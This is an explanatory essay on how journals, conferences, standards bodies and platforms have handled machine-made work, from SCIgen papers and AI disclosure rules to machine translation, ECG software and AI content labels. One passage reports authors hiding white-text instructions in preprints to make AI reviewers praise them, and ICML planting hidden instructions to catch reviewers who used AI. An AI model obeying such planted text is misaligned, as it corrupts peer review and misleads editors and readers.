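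Journals have been even less prominent in 2026. No journal is known to have published the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proof by early December. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, but left publication as a possible topic for a later meeting. That same month, Kretschmer was still urging journals to require authors to say how they had used AI, in *On AI Disclosures* (2026).

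Referees still have plenty to do. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. It has since retracted three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena reports that in around 38 of the papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily be misled. A referee could catch this by comparing the theorem stated in the paper with the one stated in the code, without reading the proof.

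Most papers still have no formal proof, and AI may help people read them. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

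## How have journals handled papers written by machines?

Mathematicians had to judge proofs too long to read, but editors in other fields have more often dealt with papers that apparently nobody had read, though anyone could have. The earliest known examples came from SCIgen, a program that the MIT graduate students Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo wrote in 2005. It produces meaningless computer science papers with graphs and citations.

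### How SCIgen got into the literature

SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with text. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, lists some of its templates for opening sentences, including one that describes an activity as a kind of problem. The program picks a template at random and fills each placeholder from lists of words and phrases that the students wrote. Some of those phrases contain placeholders too, so the program repeats the process until only words remain. The result might be "The deployment of hash tables is a robust quagmire." The sentences are mostly grammatical because people wrote the templates, but they are unrelated in meaning to one another.

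The students suspected that some conferences would accept almost anything, so they sent two SCIgen papers to one of them, the World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The conference rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter", as a non-reviewed paper, according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. The prank showed that the conference accepted papers without review, but it did not show that SCIgen had fooled any reviewer. The students raised $2,401 from 165 donors, travelled to Orlando and gave three randomly generated talks in the conference hotel, as they recount on MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page.

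They also let anyone download the program. In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used it to write 102 papers by a fictional scientist called Ike Antkare. The papers cited one another, and once Google Scholar had indexed them, Antkare ranked as the 21st most cited scientist in the world.

Labbé then looked for SCIgen papers that other people had published. His method measures how much two texts differ in which words they use and how often. SCIgen papers are unusually similar to each other because they draw on the same lists, so a clustering program puts them in one group. They also use fewer different words, about 1,500 in every 10,000, compared with about 2,200 in real computer science papers.

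He found more than 120 in the proceedings of over 30 conferences held between 2008 and 2013. Springer had published sixteen of them and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) the rest, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. It was unclear who had submitted the papers or why, and one named author said he first learned of his paper when the conference organisers contacted his university.

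IEEE removed 85 papers after Labbé reported them around 2012, and it removed a second batch in February 2014, about two months after he reported it. Springer said it learned of its sixteen papers on 11 February 2014 and announced their removal the same month (Retraction Watch's *Unfortunately, scientific publishing is not immune to fraud and mistakes* (2014) reprints its statement). Both publishers acted fairly quickly once someone told them, but an outsider had to find the papers, the oldest of which had been in print for about six years.

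IEEE's web pages for the withdrawn papers gave no reason for the withdrawal. Removing a paper without explanation leaves people who have already cited it with a dead link instead of the warning that a formal retraction gives.

Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé searched the literature again in 2021. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, they report 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. The other 197, or 81 per cent of the total, were still available without warning, and some were for sale. SCIgen papers were rare, at about 75 per million in computing and information science. But publishers had known about the program for years and could easily have screened for it.

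### ChatGPT as a co-author

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By mid-January 2023, at least four articles had credited it as a co-author, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). They included a preprint on whether ChatGPT could pass the American medical licensing exams and an editorial in a nursing education journal. These authors disclosed that they had used ChatGPT, unlike the people who submitted SCIgen papers.

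*Nature* and *Science* both had binding rules about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Nature* announced on 24 January 2023 that no language model could be an author and that researchers who used one had to say so in the methods or acknowledgements. Two days later, *Science* banned AI-generated text and figures altogether and treated violations as scientific misconduct, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, reasoned that authors certify their work as original and that text from ChatGPT is "plagiarized from ChatGPT".

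The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, followed with its own position on 13 February 2023. COPE (2023) excludes AI tools from authorship, requires authors to disclose how they used them, and holds authors responsible for everything in the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted similar rules that May.

The ban at *Science* lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023 the journal began to allow AI-written text if authors declared it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the full prompt in the methods section. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had started with a restrictive rule while they waited to see what scientists would find acceptable (Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*). They still barred reviewers from using AI, and authors from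 using AI-generated images without an editor's permission.

Publishers now broadly agree that authors should disclose their use of AI tools, but they differ on what must be disclosed. A guide from MIT Comm Lab (2023), updated in November 2026, reports that *Science* and Sage don't require authors to declare tools that only polish the language, while Elsevier and the *Nature* journals do. PLOS also asks authors how they checked the tool's output.

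### Who can answer for a paper?

Journals refuse machine authors because a program cannot be held responsible for a paper after publication, whereas copyright authorities refuse them because no person created the expression. If readers find an error, someone must answer their questions, produce the data and correct or retract the paper. If the data turn out to be invented, an employer or funder must be able to punish someone. A program cannot reliably deal with errors and has no career or reputation to lose. COPE also objects on legal grounds that a program cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement.

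In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that AI systems cannot take responsibility for papers but denies that authors must be able to. Scientific practice gives his view some support. A physics paper may have thousands of authors, few of whom could defend all of it, and journals publish papers by people who have died.

These examples show that a paper can have some authors who cannot answer for it, but they don't show that it needs no author who can. COPE's argument is therefore a good reason to require at least one accountable person, but a weaker reason to forbid naming a machine alongside that person. The practical case for the ban is that the human authors could blame a named machine. The drawback is that when a program has done most of the work, the author list doesn't show this, and readers have to rely on the disclosure statement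 to find out.

### Measuring how many authors use AI

Language models use certain words more often than people do, and the effect is visible across millions of abstracts, although nobody can reliably tell whether a model edited a particular one. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It predicted each word's frequency in 2024 by extending the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency.

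"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. In all, 379 style words, such as "crucial" and "showcasing", appeared much more often than expected from their trends. During the pandemic, by contrast, nearly all the words that jumped in frequency were about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

The researchers then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a chosen set. The share was 13.6 percentage points higher than predicted for a set of 291 rare words, and 13.4 points higher for a separate set of ten common words. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts. This is a minimum because an edited abstract may contain none of these words, or may contain one that its author would have used anyway.

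In August 2026, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second of these problems. Suppose that p is the share of papers that would contain a word if nobody used AI, and q is the share that do contain it. The share of papers written with AI help must then be at least

(q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

For example, 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", 17 points more than the predicted 33 per cent. AI could only have added the word to the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17 ÷ 67, or about 25 per cent, had AI help. The researchers repeated this with larger sets of words until almost every AI-assisted text would contain at least one of them, which brings the minimum close to the true figure.

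In an analysis of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of AI assistance by December 2025. A paper counts towards the 89 per cent even if its authors used AI on only one passage. Among random 255-word passages, an estimated 68 per cent from discussion sections and 32 per cent from methods sections showed these signs.

The estimate's main weakness is that its prediction comes from a straight line fitted to the years before ChatGPT, which becomes less reliable each year. Some scientists may have picked up words that the models use often from reading their output, and others now avoid those words. But a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley found that more than 70 per cent of respondents used AI to help with writing, so the estimate is at least plausible.

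The figures for individual countries should be read with more caution. For all of 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85 per cent of papers from South Korea and 28 per cent of those from the UK had AI help. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to use AI. But as Kobak and colleagues had pointed out, native speakers may use it just as often and delete the words that sound unnatural.

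### Whether the rules changed anything

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares 5,114 leading journals by their AI policies as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529. They then estimated the amount of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers that these journals had published since 2021. It rose at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

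That result is less damning than the title suggests. Nearly all the policies allow AI, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu also could not compare the same journal before and after its policy, because they did not know when each journal had adopted one.

He and Bu's figures on disclosure are a better test of the policies, because the policies require disclosure. They examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose over time but had reached only 0.43 per cent by early 2025, when they estimated that about forty papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosures were in journals with a policy, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference, assuming that those journals also published about two-thirds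 of the papers.

He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but Elsevier tells its authors to put them in a separate section, so the count may have missed some. Some authors had also used AI only in ways that their journal did not require them to declare. Neither factor is likely to explain a gap of forty to one.

Authors seem to disclose more when a journal asks them directly. Nair, writing for a company that sells editing services to researchers, cites two cases. When the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research asked authors during submission, 9 per cent said they had used AI, while a detector flagged 36 per cent of the abstracts. At 49 BMJ journals, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7 per cent of 25,114 manuscripts. These rates are still far below actual use. The medical editors' committee warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when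 asked (ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*).

Authors are also supposed to check what the model writes, and some clearly don't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that does not exist, the same fault that courts have found in legal briefs. About 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one such reference, compared with 1 in 458 from 2025 and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The authors, and usually an editor and reviewers too, had failed to catch these references.

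### When reviewers use AI

Reviewers have the same tools as authors and less reason to take care, because their reports are usually anonymous. *Use of AI by Reviewers*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, to disclose its use, and not to upload a manuscript to a service that might not keep it confidential.

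The big AI conferences, where much of the field's research first appears, have struggled most. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received nearly 20,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from fewer than 12,000 a year earlier. The field was already growing, so AI writing tools explain only part of the rise. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection software, analysed about 76,000 of the conference's reviews and classified 21 per cent as entirely AI-generated, compared with about 1 per cent of the papers.

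ICLR had allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After Pangram's findings, the organisers warned that they would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, and that reviewers who posted false claims could have their own papers rejected. The year before, they had used a program to privately suggest improvements to randomly chosen reviewers whose comments were vague or rude, and 27 per cent of those who received suggestions revised their reviews.

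Some authors had meanwhile started to exploit AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. Some of the instructions were in white text on a white background.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same trick to catch reviewers. For the 2026 conference, some reviewers agreed not to use AI at all, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their comments. The organisers hid an instruction in each PDF for language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a very long list. A person would almost never write both by chance. In March 2026 ICML announced that it had caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to, and it rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted or co-written.

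This is much better evidence than a style-based detector provides, and the organisers also checked each case by hand. They punished reviewers for breaking a promise, but they punished the reviewers' co-authors too. The method could only catch reviewers who gave the whole PDF to a model and pasted in the answer without noticing two odd phrases. Now that it is well known, it will probably catch fewer.

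### Limits at arXiv

Scientists post papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not peer-review it. On 31 January 2023, arXiv barred AI systems from being listed as authors, saying that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to the site's terms. UKSG (2023) reproduces the announcement.

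On 31 October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a preprint server, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise other people's research, and position papers argue for a point of view. Neither requires new results, so both are easy to produce with a language model. The section had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references.

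This rule applies regardless of who or what wrote a paper, so enforcing it doesn't require a detector. But people with something useful to say about a fast-moving subject may now have to wait months for a journal. Researchers without connections at well-known venues probably suffer most.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that authors would lose the right to post on arXiv for a year if their submission contained clear proof that they had not checked a model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user. After that, they could post only papers that a reputable venue had already accepted. All listed authors would be responsible, regardless of who used the model.

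### Venues that welcome machine authors

Stanford researchers took the opposite approach in October 2025 with the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, an online meeting that required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. AI systems also wrote the initial reviews, human experts helped choose among the best papers, and the conference accepted 48. Authors had to state how much people and AI had contributed to the ideas, experiments, analysis and writing, which gives readers more information than the usual one-line declaration.

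Authors had to disclose their use of AI to enter the conference, and doing so carried no stigma, so they had little reason to lie. This let the organisers study how AI does research, which an ordinary journal can't do if its authors hide their use of it. But a paper there does little for a scientist's career, so the conference cannot show whether people would be as honest where more is at stake.

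In early 2025, with the organisers' permission, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to an ordinary workshop at ICLR. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does. Still, reviewers judged this paper on its content, unlike "Rooter", which got in because nobody reviewed it.

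### Ban, detect, disclose or ignore?

A ban is easy to understand, and it suits cases where the harm doesn't depend on the quality of the AI's output, such as a reviewer uploading a confidential manuscript. But a general ban on authors using AI would now forbid what most of them do. It would also take a benefit away from scientists who must publish in a second language, while native speakers could more easily hide their use of AI. *Science* dropped its ban within a year, and by January 2025 only 27 of the 5,114 journals He and Bu studied had one.

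Enforcing such rules with detection software can lead to false accusations. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61 per cent of them as machine-written. They rarely made that mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors looked for predictable wording, and people still learning a language write more predictably because they have fewer words to choose from.

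Newer detectors are more accurate, but even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent could mean up to 200 wrongful accusations at a conference with 20,000 submissions. An accused author has no good way to prove innocence. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right, even a perfect detector would flag about nine in ten biomedical papers, and an editor would still not know which authors had corrected their grammar and which had invented their results.

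Disclosure rules allow the grammar correction as long as authors report it. But reporting it risks making reviewers more suspicious, and authors risk very little by saying nothing. He and Bu suggest that fear of this suspicion explains part of the gap. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) argues that disclosure is mostly symbolic because journals cannot verify the statements. Alex Glynn, who catalogues suspected cases of undisclosed AI use, blames vague exemptions for "light editing" and wants publishers to remove them and retract offending papers faster (Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). Clearer rules would help honest authors comply, but removing the exemptions would require nearly every author to declare AI use, and a statement on nearly every paper tells readers little.

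The remaining option is to judge the work and ignore how it was written. This is fair to second-language writers and would not go out of date as tools improve. The objection is that it depends on reviewers, who are already short of time. Writing a plausible paper used to take weeks, which limited how many papers reviewers had to read. A model can now produce one in hours, and fluent prose no longer suggests that the author took care.

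Journals can reduce that burden by automatically checking for faults that no careful author would leave in, as arXiv's penalty encourages. A program can look up every reference before an editor opens the manuscript, and an author wrongly accused of citing a nonexistent paper can refute the charge by producing the paper. Such checks would have caught many of the papers in Topaz's audit, but they would miss fraudulent papers that cite real work. Cabanac and Labbé found that some people who published SCIgen papers had replaced the invented references with real ones, apparently to raise the cited papers' citation counts.

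## How did standards bodies set requirements for machine translation and computer-read heart traces?

A standards body writes requirements for work it will never see, unlike an editor, who judges one paper at a time. When a machine does part of that work, the body can test the output, prescribe the steps for producing it, or specify who must check it. Translators and heart specialists were dealing with machine output by the 1960s, and the bodies that advised them made different choices.

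### ALPAC tests the translations

The first major assessment of machine translation came from an advisory committee that had no power to set standards. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about ten years, largely in the hope of reading Russian science. In October 1963 the Foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise all three agencies. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and published the committee's report in November 1966.

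The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the government had no reliable way to measure a translation's quality, so committee member John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist, devised one. He took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random. Thirty-six readers, half of whom knew Russian, rated the sentences in shuffled order without knowing where each came from. No reader saw more than one translation of the same sentence.

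The readers scored intelligibility from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). Carroll measured fidelity indirectly, by having readers rate a sentence, then look at the original, or at a careful translation if they did not know Russian, and rate how much it added to what they had understood. A high rating meant that the machine translation had lost much of the original's meaning.

Readers who didn't know Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The quickly dictated human translation, which scored 8.21, did about as well as the carefully prepared published version. A few machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones.

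ALPAC also looked at speed and cost. The US Air Force ran a service in which people corrected the computer's output (post-editing). An average document took 109 days and cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, mostly for post-editing and assembling the final pages. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, promised 50 pages in 15 days and charged the equivalent of $21.60.

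Uncorrected output cost only $7.63 per 1,000 words, but people took about twice as long to read it. The committee valued the lost time at 80 cents per reader, so the saving in dollars for a translation with N readers was

21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80 × N

Machine translation saved $13.17 when a translation had one reader but lost 43 cents when it had 18. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations, so by this calculation raw output would cost more than it saved. That assumes everyone who received a copy read all of it, but the same committee worried that some translations had no readers at all.

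In a test of post-editing, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they translated from scratch or corrected a machine's version. But the four fastest translators would lose 34 per cent of their output if they switched to post-editing, while the four slowest would gain 37 per cent.

### What the report did to funding

ALPAC found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee recommended supporting research on language and computers as a science, along with practical aids for human translators. It was impressed by the German armed forces' use of a computer to print a glossary of each document's technical terms. Translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average.

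American funding for machine translation was already falling before the ALPAC report appeared. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years. Georgetown University's project, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no money since 1963. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, though projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas carried on into the 1970s. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* reports that the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985. The report probably deepened the cuts and made them last, partly through the bad publicity that Titus (1967) thought had left the field's future uncertain.

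ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations. Its test compared people and machines on the same sentences, which most institutions in this history did not do. But as Hutchins points out, it considered only the American government's need for Russian documents and ignored businesses and other languages. It also defined machine translation as useful text that no person had edited, so it took the Air Force's use of post-editors as evidence of failure. Fifty years later, post-editing was common enough to need its own international standard.

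### ISO regulates the people instead

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Translation services* (2015), known as ISO 17100, sets requirements for how a company produces translations. The translator must have a degree in translation, another degree plus two years' experience, or five years' experience. A second person must then compare the translation with the original. The standard does not cover machine translation with post-editing, so a company cannot claim compliance with it for such work.

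ISO's *Translation services* (2017), or ISO 18587, sets requirements for "full" post-editing, which is meant to produce a text comparable to a human translation. An annex gives guidance on "light" post-editing, which is meant only to produce a text people can understand. The drafters deliberately left out the translation systems themselves because they thought the technology was changing too quickly. They also thought a standard for it might stifle innovation, or that developers might ignore it.

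That choice has helped the standard to last, because a company can apply a rule about qualified post-editors to a language model's output as easily as to an older system's. But the standard sets no minimum score for the finished translation, so a client learns that a qualified person corrected the text but not how many errors remain.

The post-editing standard also does not require a second reader, as ISO 17100 does. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* describes a continuing debate over whether post-editing counts as revising a translation or as producing a first version that still needs revision. The answer matters more as machine translations become more fluent. In one of the samples ALPAC printed, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets", which any reader would question. If a modern system leaves out a "not", the sentence may still read well, and only someone who compares it closely with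 the original will notice.

### How language models overtook the standards

The introduction to ISO 18587 states that no machine translation system produces output equal to a human translation. In March 2018, less than a year after the standard was published, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese news stories. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to judge whole articles instead of separate sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. Carroll's method had the same limitation as Microsoft's, since readers who see shuffled sentences cannot tell whether a translation uses terms consistently. But machine translation has improved greatly since 2018, and a categorical claim that no system can equal a person is a poor basis for a standard.

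ISO could have updated the standard in 2022, but a revision did not win a majority. Crossley recounts in *ISO 18587* that national experts decided to revise it anyway and started in October 2023, because so many companies now mixed human and machine work. They wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" so that the standard would clearly cover generative AI. Crossley reported that they had given up on the new title because ISO's rules did not allow it in a revision. Yet ISO lists a later draft, on which comments closed in March 2026, under the title "Post-editing of non-human translation output".

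In September, Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft, *Übersetzungsdienstleistungen* (2026), with an annex on generative AI and large language models. Another annex lists questions to help a company decide whether a text is suitable for machine translation. This is a useful addition because post-editing an unsuitable text can take longer than translating it. Crossley expected the new edition in October 2026, but DIN was taking public comments on the draft until 11 November.

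The revision of ISO 17100 is further from completion. ISO registered the project in July 2025, and a working group has prepared a draft. According to Balbo, some people in the industry want to merge the two standards. Translators now work in software that offers machine suggestions alongside stored human translations, so a single page may contain both. A standard that applies only when no machine wrote the first version is hard to use for such pages.

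### Computers learn to read heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a trace with a series of waves. Computers began interpreting these traces in the early 1960s, on equipment that Kors (1992) calls bulky and inconvenient. A program first measures the trace by removing interference, finding each wave and marking where it begins and ends. It then applies diagnostic rules to the measurements, for example that an unusually wide wave of a certain kind suggests an old heart attack. A sound rule can therefore give a wrong diagnosis if the program misplaces the start of a wave.

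Different programs gave different measurements for the same heart trace, and there was no agreed set of correct answers. European researchers led by Jos Willems in Leuven set out to provide one in a project called Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography. They built a library of traces on which cardiologists had marked the waves, so that any manufacturer could compare its program with the same reference. They then built a second collection to test the programs' diagnoses.

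*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases. Of these, 382 were people with none of the heart conditions in the study, and the rest had thickened heart muscle, a past heart attack or both. The researchers established each patient's condition from evidence other than the ECG, such as the medical history and further tests. This was the best feature of the design, because it meant the cardiologists' readings could be checked for errors as well as the programs'.

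The median program classified 69.7 per cent of the cases correctly, against 76.3 per cent for the median cardiologist. The gap was wider for heart attacks affecting the lower wall of the heart, of which the programs detected 58.8 per cent and the cardiologists 71.7 per cent. But the best programs did almost as well as the best cardiologists. Kors, van Herpen and colleagues (1992) report in *Improvement of automated electrocardiographic diagnosis by combination of computer interpretations* that, in the same project, combining several programs' results worked better than using any of the programs alone.

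The comparison did not test the diagnosis of rhythm disorders, another major use of the ECG. Its results are also too old for a hospital to use in deciding which machine to buy. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, a later comparison, notes that the programs in the early studies are no longer available.

### A technical standard and a human check

In 2003 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, published requirements for ECG machines that analyse traces. The standard used the European library to test measurements. For example, a program's figure for the duration of the main wave could differ from the reference by no more than 10 milliseconds on average. For diagnoses, manufacturers had to disclose how accurate their programs were but did not have to reach a minimum, so a machine with mediocre diagnoses could pass if its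 measurements were good enough. Setting limits only for measurements is understandable, since experts can agree more easily on where a wave starts than on how many missed heart attacks are acceptable.

Medical bodies relied on doctors to catch the remaining errors. In 2007 the American Heart Association and two other American societies recommended that a physician review every computer reading. The evidence on accuracy supported some kind of check. The Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research's *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* concluded that the best programs might recognise normal traces as well as people did, but warned users to expect both false alarms and missed problems.

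A doctor's review of a computer's ECG interpretation only helps if the doctor is willing and able to disagree with it. In 2003 Theodore Tsai, Douglas Fridsma and Guido Gatti reported an experiment in which 30 junior hospital doctors read ten ECGs, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. A correct interpretation raised the share of findings they got right from 53 to 68 per cent. When the computer was wrong, doctors who saw its interpretation gave the same wrong answer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for doctors who had not seen it. Overall, the doctors still did better with the computer's interpretations than without them.

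Frank Bogun and colleagues found the same problem in real patients in 2004. They examined the records of 1,085 people whose ECGs a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, and the label was wrong for 382 of them. In 92 of those cases the doctor who had ordered the test did not correct the error, and 39 patients received unnecessary treatment, including anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding.

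The recommendation required a doctor to look at the trace, but it did not make the doctor's judgement independent of the computer's. Having doctors read the trace before seeing the computer's answer would probably reduce the influence of its mistakes, but it would also lose much of the time the computer saves. Post-editors face the same difficulty, since they start from the machine's version of a sentence.

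### Chess tries following the computer

In chess, a player may claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rule prevents endless games, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) had long allowed exceptions for a few endings that human analysts believed took longer to win. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, completely solved many endings with five pieces. His program worked backwards from checkmate through every possible position. It showed that two bishops could beat a lone knight, an ending many experts had considered a draw, but that the win could take 66 moves.

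FIDE responded by allowing 75 moves in six kinds of ending, including that one. The new limit was still too short for some positions with two knights against a pawn, which can take 115 moves. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found an ending with six pieces that took 223 moves. FIDE abolished all the exceptions in 1992 and went back to 50 moves for every ending.

Nobody had shown that the computers were wrong. FIDE would have had to keep extending its list as computers solved more endings, and arbiters would have had to know which limit applied to each game. Few people could play such long wins accurately. A single limit was easier to apply and still served the rule's main purpose of ending games, although it turns some positions that a perfect player could win into draws.

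## Have labels for machine-made content worked?

Engineers designed a label for machine-made email long before image generators existed. By the 1990s, many people had programs that answered their email while they were away. If both people in a correspondence were away, their programs could reply to each other endlessly. In the worst cases, which engineers called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", each message triggered several more.

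### A label for email programs

To stop automatic email replies from answering each other, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, added a line called "Auto-Submitted" to the header, the part of an email that holds the addresses and times. Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (2004), also known as RFC 3834, gives automatic replies the value "auto-replied" and other automatic mail, such as a server's nightly report, the value "auto-generated". A program should not automatically answer a message with either value, so when one program sends an away notice to another, the second sends nothing back.

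Senders had a good reason to use the label, because a mail loop burdens the systems at both ends. They also didn't have to worry about how readers would react to it, since email programs don't normally display it.

There are no good figures on how many loops the label prevented. The standard also had other safeguards, such as recommending that programs, by default, send the same person the same away notice only once in seven days. Moore conceded that attackers could still exploit automatic replies by forging addresses. The label was also slow to arrive. An earlier draft by Jacob Palme was circulating by the end of 1997 but stalled over minor objections.

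### Following one picture from ChatGPT to social media

AI companies and social networks now use several kinds of label at once. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how well these labels work together (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They asked ten AI tools for lifelike images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted the results on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. OpenAI's files, including a picture from ChatGPT, contained three kinds of hidden mark.

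The simplest kind of label is metadata, which is text stored in the image file. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains a metadata field called Digital Source Type and recommends that AI image tools fill it with "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Any program can read the field, but nothing in it proves who filled it in, and many websites remove metadata from uploaded files. Platforms may also not check for it. IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, which uses this field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

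A signed record is harder to forge than an unsigned one. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the main specification for such records. The AI tool writes a statement of how it made a picture, adds a digital fingerprint calculated from the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the picture has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, and if a website removes the record, viewers can't tell that there ever was one. The coalition submitted its specification to ISO, where it became a draft international standard, ISO 22144. Approval would make the specification easier to cite in laws and contracts, but it wouldn't require platforms to display the records.

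The third kind, a hidden watermark, is a pattern of changes to the picture itself, too slight for people to see. It can survive when a website discards the metadata, but only a matching detector can find it. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled all but one.

The last step is the visible notice, which the platform or the person posting can add. Instagram and X automatically labelled ChatGPT's picture, but TikTok did not. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the metadata and signed records were gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors read had survived. Someone who saved the picture from X and posted it elsewhere would therefore probably pass on the watermark without the signed record.

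Visible notices can also be easy to miss. Instagram and YouTube put some of them in the post's description, one or two taps away. In a larger sample of posts, 40 per cent of Instagram's AI labels were placed there. Other notices are misleading. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" when people had retouched them with AI tools, then changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. A hidden mark may show that someone used an AI tool, but not whether they used it to remove a speck of dust or generate the whole scene.

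### What China and the EU require

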